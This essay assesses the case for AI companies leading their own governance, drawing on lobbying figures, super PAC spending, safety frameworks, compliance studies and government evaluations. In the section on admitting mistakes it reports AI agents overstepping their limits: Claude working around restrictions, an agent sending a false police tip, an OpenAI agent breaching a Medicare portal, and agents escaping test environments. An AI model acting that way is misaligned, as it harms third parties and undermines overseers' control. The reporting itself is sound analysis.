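Companies have also begun to spend much more on politics. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million, roughly its usual amount. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter.

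Election spending was far larger. AI developers and a few rich individuals gave over $180 million to political groups before the November midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). When Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024, only four named donations and gifts as an important channel of influence.

Much of the money went to two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend without limit on American elections if they stay independent of the candidates. They wanted opposite things. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favours light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. (Anthropic's own donations went to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not use them for elections,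 according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.)

The two networks' most expensive clash was in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 seats, and that most of the Republicans either side backed lost.

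So the midterms are good evidence that companies and their investors are trying to influence policy, but weak evidence that they have captured it. Candidates' defeats don't settle whether they have, since a politician may still avoid a fight with an industry that can spend $8 million on one primary. The split between the networks also makes it hard to say what "the industry" wants. Leung expected companies to differ in how much they cared about the public, but her argument about incentives does not explain why two companies facing similar threats would support opposite policies.

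The spending does expose a gap in that argument. The threat of regulation gives a company a reason to make the law less likely, but it can do that by lobbying as well as by behaving well. In the invented example, if spending 10 on lobbying would also cut the law's chance from 60% to 20%, the company's expected cost would fall to 30, against 50 with the voluntary standard, so it would lobby instead. The expected harm removed would drop to 16. Asked about small companies, Leung said that it had always been big companies and industry alliances that "get the kind of voice that they want" in Congress, but she did not treat this unequal access as a problem for her proposal.

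### Could anyone keep the companies honest?

A defender of Leung can reply that regulators have to get their expertise from somewhere. In a policy brief for Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, von Knebel accepts that some risks may be visible only to people close to the frontier, but warns against letting companies become regulators' only source of knowledge. This is a stronger argument for listening to companies than for letting them lead. Wei and colleagues recommend building up technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding for research, so that officials can consult people outside the companies.

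Another reply is that a regulator could be captured too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many groups with something to lose from AI, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies. That is plausible, and a regulator captured by lawyers could do real damage. But a company that wants to capture a regulator must still persuade or outmanoeuvre somebody, which a company that writes its own rules does not have to do.

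Several proposals aim to use companies' knowledge without letting them assess their own compliance. An industry can set up a self-regulatory body with power over its members. FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, can fine or expel its members. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a government agency supervises FINRA. Responsible Care had none of these features when King and Lenox studied it. For AI, Manheim and colleagues, in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), proposed a standing board that would keep updating the methods for auditing AI systems, since any fixed standard would soon be out of date.

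In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. (Hadfield was an examiner of Leung's thesis, and Clark co-founded Anthropic.) AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better methods and could lose their licences if they failed. This answers the pacing problem rather well, because the state would no longer write the detailed rules. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, as banks once shopped around for favourable credit ratings. The government would need enough expertise to notice this, so the scheme reduces the state's need for technical knowledge but doesn't remove it. The scheme also requires a law before it can begin, so the state would have to act first.

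An audience member asked Leung why anyone should trust companies with harder problems when they had not fixed biased algorithms. She replied that companies solve a problem when outsiders put the right pressure on them, and that bias had perhaps not attracted enough, though she wasn't certain why. This makes her theory difficult to test, because the amount of pressure can be used to explain both good and bad behavior. She later conceded that pressure sometimes fails, because it changes nothing unless it affects a company's profits.

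The questioner who objected that laboratories are not democratic also worried that they might not share the public's sense of right and wrong. Leung replied that people could lobby the founders of the few important laboratories individually. She said a couple of founders had spoken publicly and consistently about these issues, and she had some hope that the most important laboratories were thinking along the right lines.

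By this point the argument depended partly on the views of a few founders, as well as on profit. The public had not chosen these founders and could not remove them, and Leung had no answer for what recourse there would be if they chose wrongly.

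## What happened when AI companies went first?

Leung expected that if laboratories demonstrated workable governance, others would follow. The best test of this so far is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies wrote the first ones voluntarily, and about two years later both the European Union and California had made rules based on them.

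### From company policy to law

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, the company would pause until it had them. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Governments had already begun to push companies to act. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request, and nine more joined later. The British government also asked leading laboratories to publish safety policies before its AI summit that November. Officials asked for policies, but companies and a small non-profit, now called METR, worked out most of their contents. This is roughly the division of labour Leung had in mind, except that governments acted first.

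At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out how. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then find another way to show that they comply with the Act. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

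| Duty | Seoul commitments | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Yes, and publish it | Yes, and send it to EU officials | Yes, publish it and follow it |
| Set danger thresholds | Company chooses | Company chooses, but must cover four named risks | Company chooses |
| Hold back a model that is too risky | Yes | Yes | Only if the company's own framework says so |
| Use outside testers | Where appropriate | Yes, with exceptions | No, but the company must describe any use of them |
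| Report serious incidents | No fixed duty | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Penalty | None | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

Both governments copied the framework and left companies to choose most of the thresholds. They added deadlines for reporting incidents, and penalties, which no company could have imposed on its rivals. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

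California's SB 53 left out the promise to hold back a dangerous model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Several large companies opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own current framework, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

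This is still a much better result for Leung's argument than DNA screening, which never became a binding American rule. It also partly solves the pacing problem, because companies can update their tests without waiting for a legislature. But which models both laws cover still depends on a fixed measure, the amount of computation used in training.

### Did the companies keep their word?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and settled their disagreements with their co-authors.

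The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

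A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had agreed to report publicly on only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But the scoring was generous in places. Companies whose models produced only text got full marks for watermarking audio and images, and a company could get credit for a helpful step even if it did something contradictory elsewhere. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. It does show that more than a year after most of them had signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

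Compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy too. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Mistral, a French company, and Z.ai, which had signed under its old name of Zhipu, had still not published a full framework by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

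For this index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. The grades are therefore best read as the judgement of experts who are worried about that risk.

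The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. This finding is easier to check because the policies are public. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones. That April, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first check that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and would announce it publicly. When Anthropic gave up its promise in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

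These explanations may well be sincere, but the companies were giving the collective action problem as a reason to bind themselves less. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. No company offered to go first, and all three made a pause conditional on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together under terms that everyone could verify.

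### Admitting mistakes

Companies have been better at disclosing their own failures. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

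Outsiders might never have learned of some of these incidents. In July a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Without Anthropic's disclosure, the police would have had little reason to connect the tip with an AI company. Only Anthropic had this useful information, as Leung's argument predicts.

However, the people affected had to wait months to be told. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting Claude's false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). SB 53 probably would not have made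 either company report faster, because its deadlines apply to incidents such as deaths, injuries and the early signs of a catastrophe, which are far more serious than a false tip.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, which would put such tests outside the Commission's authority.

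If the companies that disclose incidents are the ones that get investigated, a less candid company may decide to keep quiet. Requiring every company to report incidents would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet, as long as someone could detect the incidents that companies hid.

### Do governments still lack expertise?

Leung's claim that governments don't understand the technology no longer fits Britain well. The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the UK's science and technology department, has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. Companies let it test leading models before release.

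On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test, in which an AI model attacks a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. The network had no planted weakness, so the models had to find their own way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

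Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-guarded company. It is still strong evidence of the state's abilities. Civil servants designed a test hard enough to separate two generations of the most advanced models, and the National Cyber Security Centre advised on the series of tests it belongs to. The centre responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

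The institute also gives ministers warnings that companies might prefer to soften. In a letter to the prime minister at the end of November, it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

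But much of this work depends on companies' goodwill. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, a version OpenAI doesn't offer the public. The institute gets early access by agreement and can't stop a release. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the institute (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but he couldn't order them to accept.

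Britain got much of its expertise by hiring from AI labs. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its first chief technology officer was Jade Leung.

### Leung's own path

After GovAI, Leung became governance lead at OpenAI. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that she left in 2023 for the new institute. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would step back from both full-time posts at the end of September 2026. She is now the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

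Leung's move from industry to government is weak evidence that she changed her mind about who should lead, because a job doesn't show what someone believes, and the announcements of her government posts don't quote her. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), which she wrote with 23 others while she was at OpenAI, is better evidence of her views. The lead author was Markus Anderljung, her former colleague at GovAI.

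The paper calls industry self-regulation an important first step, but says governments will have to intervene to create standards and make companies comply. It proposes a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report to regulators, and a way to enforce the standards. Enforcement could mean giving a regulator legal powers or requiring a licence to deploy the most advanced models. In the meantime, the paper recommends risk assessments before release, monitoring after it, and outside scrutiny of models.

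The paper has many authors and states that not all of them endorse every claim, so Leung may not have supported every proposal. Its general position fits her earlier view that company leadership was only a first stage. The timing is new, because the paper called for governments to start building these powers immediately.

### An agreement across borders

Leung also thought companies' global reach would help them where states were limited by their borders. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies and governments signed on 9 November 2026, is a fair test of this claim, although the French president convened it.

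Developers who signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, said it was too weak.

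Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Google and Meta did not, and neither did the United States or China, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports. (Her list has six countries and ten companies. The Dutch one has nine of each, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added and the Japanese company Sakana AI missing.)

The agreement is discouraging compared with the 2024 Seoul commitments. Google, Meta and a Chinese laboratory all signed those, promising not to deploy models whose risks they couldn't control. The new agreement came two and a half years later, when models were far more capable, but fewer of the important companies signed it and it contains no such promise. It also commits its signatories to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Companies' global reach is therefore not enough to get around the scale mismatch, because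 they still need states for standards.

### The case against self-government, and for it

Some of the sharpest criticism of company-led governance has come from people who tried to make it work. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board and voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The following May, they concluded in The Economist that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". OpenAI's structure for governing itself was unusually strong. Its non-profit board had a duty to put the mission ahead of investors' returns and the power to remove the chief executive, but Altman returned to the job after the board dismissed him.

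Toner and McCauley were parties to the dispute, and their successors on the board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, rejected their account. Taylor and Summers cited an outside law firm's review, which found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. This weakens the case that the episode was about safety. It matters less for the question of who controlled the company, because staff and investors overturned the board's decision, whatever the reason for it.

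The best argument for continued company leadership is that companies sometimes act responsibly before anyone can make them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. The company gave the model to a limited group of partners instead of releasing it to the public. No law required this, and it presumably cost Anthropic sales. The American government stepped in that June over a successor with more safeguards, using export controls, which were designed for a different purpose.

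Wang and colleagues mostly criticise voluntary commitments, but add that these commitments let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk. Companies can also apply them in countries with very different laws. A defender of Leung could fairly say that the EU and California would have written worse rules in 2025 without two years of company experiments to copy.

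All this supports letting companies develop the methods, but it is a much weaker argument for letting each company decide when a model is too dangerous, because the public then depends on the least careful company. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a danger threshold to a decision about deployment.
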